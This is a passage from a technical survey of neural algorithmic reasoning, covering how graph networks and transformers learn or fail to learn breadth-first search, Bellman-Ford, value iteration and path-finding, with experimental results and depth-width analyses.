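Saldyt and Kambhampati hypothesize that gradient descent works best for shallow parallel algorithms. They define these using NC, the class of problems that many processors can solve in parallel in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. Breadth-first search can explore all the neighbours of reached nodes at once, while depth-first search has to finish one branch before starting the next. Computer scientists consider depth-first search inherently sequential when a fixed order of the nodes decides which branch comes first.

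Depth-first search also has longer and more complicated hints, which could explain the difference in accuracy. Saldyt and Kambhampati therefore lengthened the hints for breadth-first search by adding one neighbour at a time, and removed all but the most important hints for depth-first search. Neither change had much effect.

These controls don't rule out other explanations. Networks learn breadth-first search without any hints, so longer hints don't necessarily make them explore neighbours one at a time. Errors may also spread further in depth-first search, where a wrong turn changes the order of later visits and can make many predecessors wrong, while an error in breadth-first search often affects fewer nodes. Networks can still learn depth-first search, since the network of Jürß and colleagues with a stack at every node solved it on graphs three times the training size.

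The link to NC is also loose, because NC classifies problems, not algorithms. Bellman-Ford can need 1,023 rounds on a graph with 1,024 nodes, which is far too many for NC. The shortest-path problem is in NC because another algorithm needs only 10 rounds on a graph of that size, since it joins pairs of paths and so doubles the number of edges covered in each round. Knowing that a problem is in NC is therefore not enough to predict which algorithm a network will learn for it.

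Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023), in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*, had already compared sequential and parallel algorithms for the same tasks. They argue that sequential algorithms waste most of a graph network's computation. If the network has 64 nodes and the algorithm updates one per step, the other 63 only have to copy their old values.

The parallel algorithm for searching a sorted list compares every item with the target at once. The parallel sorting algorithm lets neighbouring items swap in alternating pairs, while bubble sort makes one comparison at a time. The parallel algorithm for strongly connected components runs breadth-first search forwards and backwards from a node and keeps the nodes that both searches reach, while the sequential one, Kosaraju's algorithm, uses depth-first search. Engelmayer and colleagues trained on inputs of up to 16 nodes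 and tested on 64. Each cell gives the accuracy for the sequential algorithm, then for the parallel one.

| Network | Searching | Sorting | Connected components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | 67% / 100% | 58% / 78% | 26% / 41% |
| Graph attention | 3% / 100% | 29% / 34% | 29% / 77% |
| Message passing | 80% / 100% | 35% / 52% | 34% / 75% |
| Pointer graph network | 77% / 100% | 51% / 62% | 35% / 82% |

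The parallel algorithm was better in every comparison, though the sorting results come from three runs that differed widely. When Engelmayer and colleagues shrank the vectors to 8 numbers, the message-passing network did better on bubble sort.

Wasted work explains only part of this. In the worst case, the two algorithms for connected components keep an equally small share of nodes busy, yet accuracy more than doubled from one to the other in three of the four networks. Engelmayer and colleagues point out that repeating a step of breadth-first search leaves finished nodes unchanged, so idle nodes need no special treatment. They conclude that low efficiency can harm learning, but high efficiency does not ensure success.

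Saldyt and Kambhampati discuss two other explanations. The first is a scalar bottleneck. A compiled algorithm stores each important quantity in a single number, while trained networks usually spread information over many. The second is that many computations fit the training data, and the compiled one may be rare among them. The poor results of the 500-weight networks are consistent with both. All three explanations could be true at once, and the experiments do not show how much each contributes.

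### Premature floods in breadth-first search

A network can fit its hints perfectly and still have learned a different rule. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) trained a network on breadth-first search with 23 different random seeds. The 6,000 training graphs came from the SALSA-CLRS distribution and had at most 16 nodes. Each node's input was its degree divided by 8, plus marks showing whether it was the source and whether it had already been reached. Each node also had a hidden state, a vector that the network updated at each step.

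Two kinds of test graph, mazes and chains of cliques, required much longer searches. The mazes had about two neighbours per node and took up to about 400 steps on average. The chains had up to 64 cliques, each a group of 16 nodes that are all connected to one another, and the longest chains took about 77 steps on average.

All 23 networks solved the mazes, but only 17 solved the long chains. The other six followed the search exactly at first, then marked nodes as reached before the search got to them. One was correct for 15 steps on one graph, made its first errors at step 16 and had marked every node by step 17. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi call this a premature flood. On the training graphs, all six had reproduced every hint at every step.

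To find the cause, they reset the trained networks' hidden state to zero every four steps, keeping the record of reached nodes and leaving the weights unchanged. This repaired five of the six networks, so the hidden state was carrying the error from step to step in at least those five. The sixth starts to flood by step 5, so the resets may have come too late.

Setting the degree input to 1.0 at every node, as if each had eight neighbours, repaired all six networks. Nodes in the chains have at least 15 neighbours, which gives an input of 1.88 or more, and only one of the 61,200 training nodes had an input that high. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi confirmed the cause by setting the input to 1.9 in a maze, which made all six networks flood although the maze had not changed. Higher inputs also made the networks flood sooner. One network flooded after 48 steps at an input of 1.6, after 16 at 1.9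 and after 2 at 3.0.

The hidden state might instead have been counting steps, with the high input only triggering a response to the count. To test this, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi gave the networks a typical input for some steps before switching to the true one. The network in the previous example normally floods at step 16 on the chains. After 32 steps of typical input, it would flood at step 33 if it counted steps, and at step 48 if its hidden state moved only in response to unusual inputs. It flooded at step 40. By a criterion set in advance, none of the six networks counted steps. Three drifted in response to the unusual input, and the other three fell in between.

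The training data did almost nothing to prevent this drift. In 99% of the training graphs, the search takes at most five steps, and only 156 nodes in the whole training set are reached after the fifth step. By then "reached" is nearly always the right answer, so a hidden state that drifts towards it causes no training error.

### Which remedies removed the floods

The table compares several remedies on the two longest kinds of chain and on random graphs with 800 nodes. The random graphs have about 17 neighbours per node, but a search takes only about four steps.

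| Change | Networks perfect on long chains | Node accuracy on dense random graphs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 23 | 41% |
| Set degree input to 1.0 after training | 23 of 23 | 100% |
| Train without degree input | 23 of 23 | 100% |
| Add 200 chains of eight cliques to training | 23 of 23 | 100% |
| Add 2,000 long, sparse grids to training | 22 of 23 | 25% |
| Stop gradients between steps | 23 of 23 | 72% |
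| Erase the hidden state at every step | 23 of 23 | 59% |
| Start some training runs from random states | 22 of 23 | 35% |
| Progressive loss | 18 of 23 | 47% |

The three changes that worked on both kinds of graph all dealt with the degree input. Breadth-first search doesn't use degrees, so removing the input does no harm here, but other tasks may need it. Training on dense graphs also worked when the added graphs required searches no longer than those on the original graphs. Training on long, sparse graphs prevented most floods but left the networks inaccurate on dense graphs. Variety in the degrees of the training graphs evidently mattered more than the length of the search.

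Stopping gradients means the hidden state still passes forward, but an error at one step no longer adjusts how the network computed earlier states. Stopping them prevented every flood in the main network, but it did not work in general. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi removed the degree input and replaced the averages over neighbours with sums, 10 of 23 networks failed with stopped gradients, compared with 15 without. With a different rule for updating the hidden state, all 23 failed either way. The progressive loss, which trains the network to continue from randomly chosen steps, hardly helped.

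Floods also occurred in networks from SALSA-CLRS that take no degree input and use a maximum as their aggregator. Among the networks that fitted small graphs well, three of seven with one architecture flooded on the longest chains, as did one of ten with another and none of eight with a third. The floods started at nearly the same step in mazes as in chains, so an unusual number of neighbours did not trigger them. The cause is still unknown. One network flooded from about step 18 on 199 of 200 large graphs from the benchmark. On most of the benchmark's other test sets, the search ends before such a flood could begin.

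### A Bellman-Ford circuit with ten connections

*MINAR* looks for the circuit, the part of a trained graph network that produces its output. It runs the network on a normal graph and on a corrupted copy, then estimates for each connection how much the output would change if that connection carried the corrupted signal instead of the normal one. It then builds the circuit by joining the most important connections into complete paths from input to output.

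The first network it examined was well matched to the intended algorithm and did learn it. This network had two layers and a min aggregator, and was trained with the kind of small graphs and sparsity penalty that Nerem and colleagues had used for Bellman-Ford. Ten of its 18,240 connections were enough to reproduce the algorithm, which is the number in the sparsest solution, according to Nerem and colleagues' proof. The ten connections alone had a test error of 0.0545, slightly below the full network's 0.0578. Removing those ten from the full network raised the error to about 21,900. Networks trained from four other starting points had equivalent circuits made of different neurons.

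A second network learned breadth-first search at the same time, and its circuit was almost identical, with 11 connections. The network did not spread a "reached" mark from node to node. Instead, its output for reachability was

$$2.6463 - 0.2927\,h,$$

where $h$ is the network's internal value for the distance. The output is positive, meaning "reachable", if $h$ is below about 9.04. Unreachable nodes keep a very large starting distance, so they end up above this threshold.

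The shortcut classified every node in the test set correctly, including nodes in graphs larger than those in training. It should still fail on a reachable node whose path is long enough to push $h$ above the threshold. Breadth-first search would not make this mistake, since it ignores edge weights. Testing on more graphs would not expose the shortcut unless some of them had such long paths.

*MINAR* also found that a network's internal computation can keep changing after its accuracy has settled. The Bellman-Ford network did well on larger graphs after about 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set), but the ten connections of the final circuit did not work on their own until about epoch 3,000. The smallest circuit found at epoch 1,000 had 73 connections, and the one at epoch 2,000 had 31. The extra connections contributed to the computation, which the sparsity penalty gradually concentrated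 in fewer neurons.

In an earlier version of the experiment, nodes received no message from themselves, so the aggregator could not compare a node's old distance with the new routes. The update MLP learned to make this comparison with a single ReLU. The final circuit, with 17 connections, did not work on its own until about epoch 18,000. This shows that a network can learn to compute a minimum that the designer did not build in, at least for two numbers and with a strong push towards sparse weights.

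### Restricting what a network carries between steps

Floods and the insertion-sort shortcut both depend on vectors in which a network can store information that the algorithm doesn't use. One remedy is to discard those vectors after every step. In *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024), Bohde and colleagues point out that an algorithm's next state depends only on its current state, which is called the Markov property. Their ForgetNet therefore uses only the input and the current hints. It was hard to train, so they also built G-ForgetNet, which adds a gate that can let some of the history through and a penalty that discourages the gate from opening. Both networks did better than earlier ones on CLRS-30.

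Discarding the history works only if the hints contain everything the algorithm needs to remember, because the network has nowhere else to store it. It also doesn't prevent errors within a single step. The network in the table above that erases its hidden state is close to ForgetNet, and it never flooded on the long chains. But it averaged only 59% on dense random graphs because it still misused the degree input.

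*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) goes further by allowing the network only a fixed set of states. The network handles numbers such as edge weights separately and learns from examples of the correct transitions between states. This design makes it possible to prove that the learned algorithm is correct for any input, because a finite number of states means that every kind of transition can in principle be checked. Such a check is impossible when the state is an arbitrary vector. But the designer has to choose the states and supply the correct transitions.

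Mylonas and Spyropoulos applied the same idea to insertion sort. They arranged the numbers in a chain and gave each position one of six states, such as "left element of the current comparison". The network received the result of each comparison and learned when to swap neighbours and how to change the states. After training on lists of 16 numbers, it correctly sorted every test list of 64 or 128 numbers.

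The network also had an extra node that collected information from the whole chain, because distant positions would otherwise receive no signal that an insertion had finished. Mylonas and Spyropoulos expected the network to learn this signal from training on the correct states and swaps. It did not, and it failed to sort any list correctly, even of length 16. They had to add a separate target for the extra node, indicating whether the insertion should continue. The successful network follows insertion sort, but the designers had supplied nearly all of its logic.

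Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the vectors continuous. They start from weights that implement a known algorithm and limit how far training can move them. Under a stability condition, their bound on the difference between training and test error grows in proportion to the permitted distance. Their case study classifies images of textures, so it provides no direct evidence about graph algorithms. The approach addresses the problem Saldyt and Kambhampati found when they continued training from compiled weights. However, a small change in the weights can still have a large effect if the network repeats a step hundreds of times, and someone must again know the algorithm in advance.

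### What a good score says about the algorithm inside

Wrong answers reveal more than right ones about whether a network is executing an algorithm exactly. An exact algorithm makes no mistakes on valid inputs, so a single error shows that the network is not executing it exactly. A perfect score supports only the conclusion that the network gives correct answers on inputs that resemble the test inputs in every property that affects the network, including some that the algorithm does not use. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi probed six networks that had solved all the long chains, and five of them also flooded when the degree input was high enough. The perfect scores of those five depended on the test graphs staying below that level.

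A score also applies to only one set of trained weights. The 23 networks had the same architecture and training data, but no one could have predicted the six failures from the score of one of the 17 that succeeded. Even if all 23 had succeeded, the true failure rate for new random seeds could plausibly be as high as 12%.

Researchers need evidence about a network's internal steps to claim that it executes a particular algorithm. They can change the network's state or inputs and check whether the effects match the algorithm, isolate a small circuit that is necessary and sufficient, or restrict the network until they can check every transition. For the Bellman-Ford network in *MINAR*, the circuit and the proof agree, so it is reasonable to say that the network learned Bellman-Ford. For most networks that score well on CLRS-30, the evidence supports only the claim that they usually give the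 right answers on graphs like those in the benchmark.

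## Value iteration inside planning agents

In the experiments so far, the network's only task was to run an algorithm. An agent in a game or control problem has to choose actions, and value iteration would find the best ones if the agent had a table of states, rewards and transition probabilities. The agent isn't given this table, so several researchers have trained a graph network to run value iteration and built it into an agent that learns the rest.

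### An expectation inside a maximum

To write value iteration as message passing, let states be nodes and let each action be its own kind of edge. Deac, Bacon and Tang (2020), in *Graph neural induction of value iteration*, build a separate graph for every action $a$, in which edges connect a state $s$ with the states $s'$ that $a$ can lead to. With the expected reward $r(s,a)$ written separately, the familiar update is

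$$v_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v_k(s') \Big].$$

Each message is a neighbour's value multiplied by the discount and the transition probability. The aggregator sums the messages within one action's graph, and the update adds the reward. A final step takes the maximum across the actions' graphs. Value iteration therefore has to merge values in two ways, first by summing and then by taking the maximum, whereas Bellman-Ford has only one way of merging messages.

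Suppose a safe action leads to a state worth 5, and a risky one leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 2 with equal probability. With a discount of 0.9 and no immediate rewards, the safe action is worth 4.5 and the risky one 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the current state is worth 5.4. A network that took one maximum over all the neighbouring states would return 9, because it would treat the risky action's outcome as something the agent can choose.

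Value iteration networks, the grid-based precursor from 2016, use the same match between network structure and algorithm on maps. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) explains that their convolutions apply one set of transition probabilities at every position.

### How many sweeps are enough

Discounting limits the number of sweeps needed. In each sweep, neither averaging over outcomes nor taking a maximum can increase the largest error over all states, and the discount then multiplies that error by $\gamma$. After $k$ sweeps, the largest error is therefore at most $\gamma^k$ times its initial value.

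If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount is 0.9, no value exceeds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the error is at most 10 when all values start at zero. An error of 0.01 requires

$$10 \times 0.9^k \le 0.01, \qquad k \ge \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln(1/0.9)} \approx 65.6,$$

or 66 sweeps. The number is the same for ten states and for a million. It does depend on the discount, and at 0.99 it rises to 917. Bellman-Ford has no discount, so nothing shrinks the error from round to round, and a path graph with 1,000 nodes can need 999 rounds.

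The bound applies to the values and doesn't guarantee that an agent will choose the right action. If the earlier row of states, where only entering the goal earns a reward of 1, had 1,000 states instead of three, no value would exceed 1, and 44 sweeps would bring the error below 0.01. But after those 44 sweeps, a state 60 steps from the goal and the next state toward the goal would both still have the value 0, so the agent would have no reason to prefer stepping forward to staying. The number of sweeps needed to act correctly therefore grows with distance from the goal, because the sweeps have to carry the reward back to the agent's state.

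*Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* (2022) notes that a grid planner with a longer horizon needs more iterations to carry value from the goal to the remaining positions. In *Highway Value Iteration Networks* (2024), increasing a network's depth from 60 to 300 layers improved its success rate by 69% on 25 × 25 mazes with routes of 130 to 230 steps.

### An executor trained on random problems

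Deac and colleagues trained their network on random decision problems with 20 states and 5 actions. At each step, the network learned to predict the result of one exact sweep of value iteration. In testing, it ran on its own outputs until the values settled. The table shows the squared error of those values and how often the resulting policy matched the optimal one.

| Test problems | States | Actions | Mean squared error | Policy accuracy |
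|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graphs, as in training | 20 | 5 | 0.457 | 97.75% |
| Random graphs | 100 | 20 | 5.154 | 99.32% |
| Trees | 100 | 20 | 5.494 | 95.19% |
| Grids | 100 | 20 | 5.416 | 91.3% |
| Lines | 100 | 20 | 5.643 | 89.34% |
| 8 × 8 mazes | about 20 | 8 | 4.95 | 69.86% |

On larger problems, the values became much worse while the policies stayed good because, as Deac and colleagues explain, a policy depends only on how the values compare with one another. One variant with attention had a smaller squared error (3.765) on 100-state problems, but its policies were right only 89.69% of the time.

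The policy score is also a lenient test. To get a policy, Deac and colleagues put the network's values into the exact formula above, with the true rewards and probabilities. If the network gave every state the same value, the formula would pick the action with the highest immediate reward. On dense random problems this is probably often the best choice, since every action leads to a similar mixture of states. The results for different aggregators also suggest that the test is lenient. With 100 states, the sum and the mean both scored 99.32% and the maximum scored 99.22%, although a maximum is the wrong operation for computing an expectation.

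The main version used only linear layers, so its message function could not multiply a probability by a value. A version with a two-layer message function did about equally well. Under linear algorithmic alignment, neither should extrapolate value iteration exactly, because this multiplication is nonlinear and is not built into the architecture.

The mazes are harder because the right move depends on where it leads. Deac and colleagues attribute the drop to training on dense graphs with random transitions. They suggest training on problems that share known properties of the target environment, such as determinism.

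### Fewer examples on grid worlds

Li and Littman (2021) tested the sample complexity claim directly in *Towards Sample Efficient Agents through Algorithmic Alignment (Student Abstract)*. Their Deep Graph Value Network connects every state to every other and learns the transition probabilities through attention. It sums over possible next states for each action, and a small network then learns to take the maximum. The task was to rank a given state by its value in a slippery grid world, where the agent may not move in the direction it chose. A second version added obstacles and fire.

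With a fixed number of training examples, an MLP's accuracy fell sharply on 8 × 8 grids, while the graph network still did well. The graph network also needed fewer examples to reach good accuracy there. This agrees with the theorem of Xu and colleagues, but the only baseline was a plain MLP. The graph network's final layer takes the vectors of all states as one list, so it accepts only one grid size. It also learned from correct answers, whereas an agent has to learn from rewards.

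### Planning over imagined states

An agent's observations are often images or lists of measurements rather than graphs. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Veličković and Blundell (2021) proposed a general solution in which a processor first learns to imitate an algorithm on abstract inputs and is then placed in a larger network that learns to translate raw data into the processor's vectors.

*Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (2021) applies this to value iteration. Its agent, XLVIN (executed latent value iteration network), chooses an action in four steps:

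1. An encoder turns the observation into a vector.
2. A learned world model predicts the vector of the next state for every possible action. Repeating this produces a small tree of imagined states. With three actions and a depth of two, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 nodes.
3. The executor, a graph network already trained on value iteration, passes messages over the tree.
4. A linear layer reads the current state's vectors from before and after this step and outputs the probability of each action. Another estimates the state's value.

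Reinforcement learning trains everything except the executor, whose weights stay frozen to preserve its ability to perform value iteration. An additional loss keeps the predicted vector of the next state close to the encoding of the actual next state and far from the encodings of other states.

Earlier agents of this kind, such as ATreeC, predicted single numbers for the rewards and values of imagined states and applied the value iteration formula to them. According to the 2021 paper, this creates an algorithmic bottleneck. Suppose two actions lead to states worth 5 and 4, but early in training the agent estimates the second at 6. The maximum selects the 6, and the agent passes back 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 instead of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Later steps receive only that number, which doesn't show that the estimate behind it was poor. A vector could also carry information about the kind of state or the reliability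 of the estimate, which the final layers could learn to use.

The paper compares XLVIN with two baselines in eight settings with little training data, drawn from classical control, navigation and Atari games. The baselines are ATreeC and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy by trial and error without planning. After ten training episodes of CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, XLVIN came close to the maximum score of 200 and PPO reached about half of it. The agents trained for 100 episodes each on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, and MountainCar, where it drives an underpowered car out of a valley. Both baselines stayed at the lowest possible scores, −500 and −200 respectively, while XLVIN scored higher, even when its executor had trained only on random graphs unrelated to the task.

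An earlier version, *XLVIN* (2020), also matched value iteration networks on mazes, where the states and transitions are known.

### Continuous actions

XLVIN has to list every action, which is impossible when an action is a continuous quantity such as a force. *Continuous Neural Algorithmic Planners* (He, Veličković and colleagues, 2022) divides each dimension of the action into a few bins. On a continuous version of MountainCar, with ten bins and 100 training episodes, the agent scored 63.4 with an executor trained on random graphs and 55.7 with one trained on graphs that imitate the car's two directions, compared with −5.0 for PPO.

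Simulated robots have too many possible actions to consider them all, even after binning. HalfCheetah, a running robot, has six action dimensions, and 11 bins for each give about 1.8 million actions. The agent therefore sampled ten actions per state. It beat PPO on HalfCheetah, on a swimming robot and on a walking humanoid with 17 action dimensions. On a task where the humanoid has to stand up, its rewards were not clearly different from PPO's.

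Planning further ahead did not improve the average score on MountainCar, which was 63.4 with one executor step, 34.5 with two and 43.6 with three. Results varied too much between runs to prove that one step is best, but there is no sign that more steps help. He and colleagues suggest that deeper graphs need more training data, or that errors build up as the agent applies its world model repeatedly. The score also fell to −8.9 with 50 bins and −13.5 with 100, although finer bins allow more precise control.

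These results make it harder to attribute the improvement to value iteration. One step of lookahead involves little planning, and a maximum over ten sampled actions can miss the best of 1.8 million actions.

### Which part produces the gain

XLVIN differs from its PPO baseline in at least three ways. It has an executor, a world model with its own training loss, and more layers. Comparing the whole agent with PPO cannot separate the effects of these differences. The baseline used by He and colleagues has the same limitation, because it keeps only the encoder and the output layers. Comparing XLVIN with ATreeC comes closer to testing the bottleneck, but the two agents also train their world models differently.

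Ong (2023), in *Probing the foundations of neural algorithmic reasoning*, removed only the executor. Ong rebuilt XLVIN for Acrobot, using an executor that predicted the best next states almost perfectly on unfamiliar problems, and trained each agent 20 times. Each result is the probability that a randomly chosen run of one agent beats a randomly chosen run of another, so 0.5 means no difference.

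| Comparison on Acrobot | Probability that XLVIN does better |
|---|---|
| PPO baseline, one training pass per batch | no clear difference from 0.5 |
| PPO baseline, ten passes per batch | about 0.8 |
| XLVIN without the executor, ten passes | 0.510 |
| Standard MLP agent, ten passes | about 0.27 |

XLVIN also showed no clear advantage in an independent codebase when trained with one pass per batch, the original setting. With ten passes it clearly beat the baseline, but it did just as well without its executor, so the gain must have come from the world model, its training loss or the extra layers. The original baseline was probably also weak, since a standard agent with two small MLPs and no world model beat XLVIN in about 73% of comparisons (last row).

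This is the most informative ablation, though it covers only one environment, and Ong did not test Atari games, where planning might matter more. Ong also changed XLVIN so that its output layers receive the executor's results for the neighbouring states as well as the current one.

Ong tested the bottleneck argument separately, using shortest paths. A network had to predict, from an image of a map from the game Warcraft, each tile's predecessor on the shortest path from the top left corner. It trained on 12 × 12 maps, and the tests included 18 × 18 maps. If single numbers were the bottleneck, a frozen executor that works with vectors should have beaten an exact Bellman-Ford routine that works with one predicted cost per edge. The executor did not beat the routine, though both beat networks with no algorithmic part.

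Unfreezing the executor improved it substantially, which contradicts the reason for freezing it in XLVIN. But a graph network that started from random weights did about as well, and did better when the task also required a fixed rule for choosing between equally short paths. The network's structure evidently helped more than training it on the algorithm. This supports the original thesis of algorithmic alignment, which is about structure, and weakens the case for transferring a trained executor.

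The best module overall ran many exact copies of Bellman-Ford in parallel, each on its own set of predicted costs. Every copy still worked with single numbers, so Ong concluded that the bottleneck comes from having only one copy. Each training pass through the data took the module 11.4 seconds, compared with 42.5 for the frozen executor. The experiment used correct paths as training targets, so it does not show whether parallel copies would help an agent that learns from rewards.

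Work from 2025 does not answer the question about XLVIN. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) uses graph networks directly as value and policy functions over the states of planning problems. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* instead uses reinforcement learning to train networks on graph algorithms.

### A planner that the designer supplies

XLVIN learns to represent states and predict the results of actions, but its designers decided that it would expand a tree, and chose the tree's depth and the algorithm run on it. An agent that learns to plan without a built-in planner would have to learn all of this through training, which makes XLVIN a useful comparison. On Acrobot, an agent with an accurate planner inside it performed equally well when Ong removed the planner. A claim of learned planning therefore needs evidence that the agent's performance depends on the planner.

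## How transformers compute and fail to compute paths in graphs

A standard transformer is not designed to compute shortest paths, so to find paths it must learn during training to carry out the steps of a search across its layers. Because the number of layers is fixed, the longest path it can handle depends on how far each layer extends the search.

### How far six layers can reach

Suppose a transformer with six layers has to decide whether a path connects two nodes. If it starts at one node and moves one edge further in each layer, it covers 6 edges. It gets much further by searching from every node at the same time. At the start, it stores a list of each node's neighbours, which are one edge away. In the first layer, it adds the neighbours' lists to each node's list, which then includes every node within two edges. In the second layer, it adds the lists of the nodes two edges away. Those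 lists also extend two edges by then, so each node's list now extends four. The distance doubles with each layer, so six layers cover 64 edges.

Attention can even triple the distance. Let $A$ be the table of a graph's edges, with a 1 for every connected pair and for every node with itself. The entry of $A^k$ for two nodes is positive exactly when they are at most $k$ edges apart. If the tokens hold the rows of $A^k$, one attention step can compute

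$$A^k \cdot A^k \cdot A^k = A^{3k}.$$

The first product compares two nodes and is positive if some third node lies within $k$ edges of both, so the two can be up to $2k$ edges apart. The second product copies the matching node's information about the nodes within $k$ edges of it, which extends the reach to $3k$ edges.

| Layers | One edge per layer | Doubling | Tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
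| 3 | 3 | 8 | 27 |
| 6 | 6 | 64 | 729 |

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers and non-negative weights can be correct on every graph whose connected nodes are at most $3^L$ edges apart, but that no choice of weights makes it correct on every graph where that distance reaches $3^L+1$. The limit therefore triples with each layer. Trained networks, whose weights could also be negative, were more than 99% accurate up to 9 edges with two layers and 27 edges with three, and unreliable beyond that.

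A graph network extends paths by only one edge per round, but it can run for more rounds on a larger graph. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, so even if every layer tripled the path length, a six-layer model could compute paths of at most 729 edges.

Training can find the doubling scheme, at least on a simple task. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, used sequences of letters in which each hop goes from a letter to the one that followed its most recent earlier occurrence. In the sequence baebcabebdea, one hop from the final a leads to b, and a second hop leads to c. They proved that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for $k$ hops. Trained networks with four, five and six layers handled up to 4, 8 and 16 hops, matching the formula, and their attention patterns resembled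 the intermediate results of the proof. The training data may have helped, because each network trained on every number of hops from 0 to 16 at once and so received the answers for 2, 4 and 8 hops, which doubling builds on.

### What the depth counts leave out

Doubling requires storing information about many other nodes for every node. If each token stores a full list of the nodes reachable from its own, a graph with 1,000 nodes needs about 1,000 bits per token. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved that much narrower vectors can be enough. Their proof uses a model of parallel computing in which many machines with small memories exchange messages in rounds. One transformer layer can simulate one round, because attention can deliver each message to the right token. Applying this to known parallel algorithms gives a transformer that uses on the order of $\log D$ layers to find the connected parts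 of a graph, where $D$ is the largest distance between connected nodes. Its width grows only as $N^\epsilon$, where $N$ is the length of the input and $\epsilon$ can be any fixed positive number.

Using fewer layers is probably impossible at small widths. The lower bound depends on a widely accepted conjecture that such machines need about $\log N$ rounds to distinguish one ring of $N$ nodes from two rings of $N/2$ nodes each.

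Shortest paths seem to be harder. In *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024) grouped tasks by the size of transformer they require. Counting nodes or finding a node's degree takes a single narrow layer. Connectivity in undirected graphs takes logarithmic depth and a width of $N^\epsilon$. For shortest paths and for reachability along directed edges, their construction also has logarithmic depth, but its width grows as $N^{1/2+\epsilon}$, so an input 100 times longer needs vectors somewhat more than 10 times wider.

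These proofs allow the MLP at each token to compute any function, so they measure only the communication between tokens, not the computation within each one. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives a more explicit construction, with one token for every pair of nodes $(i,j)$ and one for every triple $(i,k,j)$. In each iteration, each triple's token checks whether paths from $i$ to $k$ and from $k$ to $j$ have already been found, and each pair's token then checks whether any of its triples succeeded. Dudzik and Veličković's graph network for Floyd-Warshall has the same arrangement of pairs and triples.

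The construction has $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers for $n$ nodes, so 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion. Since the repeated layers share their weights, the same network works for every size if it runs for enough iterations. But the construction also needs $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, which is 2.1 million tokens for 128 nodes and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion. For large graphs, input length is therefore a much tighter limit than depth.

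Width is a poor substitute for depth. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve connectivity for all graph sizes, even if its width grows polynomially, unless standard conjectures in complexity theory are false. Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks*, describe a constant-depth transformer that solves connectivity with high probability when its width is slightly more than linear in the number of nodes. The two results are compatible because this construction gathers a compressed description of the entire graph in one token and leaves the search to that token's MLP, which again may compute any function.

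Experiments on a related problem support the same conclusion. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track the product of a growing sequence of permutations. By their fitted formulas, increasing the depth from 12 to 24 layers extends the length they can handle from about 55 permutations to about 310, while doubling the width of a six-layer network adds only about 7.

### Two six-layer networks with different algorithms

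In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer on binary trees with 16 nodes. The input listed the edges in random order, followed by the goal and the root, and the network had to output the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it output the full path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

This network mostly works backwards from the goal, one edge at a time. The first layer attaches the name of each node's parent to that node and copies the goal to the last position. Each of the other five layers looks up the parent of the node reached so far, so the network climbs five edges in total. Because every node in a tree has only one parent, the search never has to choose between routes.

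To test the explanation, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced an attention head's output with its output on a different tree. The two trees had little in common except the node that the head should have found at that point. The network performed nearly as well as before on paths of up to five edges, so that node was evidently the only information in the heads' output that mattered. For longer paths, the network also climbs the tree from other nodes in parallel, stores the partial paths at unrelated token positions and joins them at the end. If that fails, it uses a rough rule that checks whether the current node's children are leaves.

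Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found something closer to doubling. Their six-layer network received a directed graph without cycles, a start and a goal, and had to name the next node on a path to the goal. They changed individual attention weights to see which ones affected the answer, then changed parts of the input to see what information those weights depended on. In almost all of the 2,000 graphs they examined, the network reached its answer through a chain of merges, each adding one node's set of reachable nodes to another's. An untrained network showed no such chains. This fits the hypothesis that training favours parallel algorithms.

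The networks merged sets inefficiently, often combining smaller ones than the largest available, because they had more layers than the task required. One network trained on searches of up to 12 steps also solved searches of 13 and 14 steps but none longer, although four full doublings would have reached 16.

Other training set-ups lead to other methods. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a transformer that learned to find shortest paths by comparing distances between learned vectors, without working through the graph layer by layer. The number of layers sets an upper limit on the search but does not determine which algorithm the transformer learns.

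### Training graphs that match the depth

Saparov and colleagues found that whether their network learned to search depended largely on the training graphs. They trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes. In ordinary random graphs, the network rarely has to look more than one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did poorly even when it had to look only five steps ahead. A network trained on a balanced distribution, in which every search length up to 20 was equally common and simple rules did not help, was nearly perfectly accurate on every kind of graph tested.

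Ye and colleagues found that graphs can also be too deep. They trained standard two-layer transformers to predict which pairs of nodes are connected in random 20-node graphs. The networks got almost every new graph of this kind entirely right, but almost none of the graphs made of two separate chains or two separate groups of fully connected nodes. Capacity was not the problem, because the longest path in a chain of 10 nodes has 9 edges, which two layers should be able to handle.

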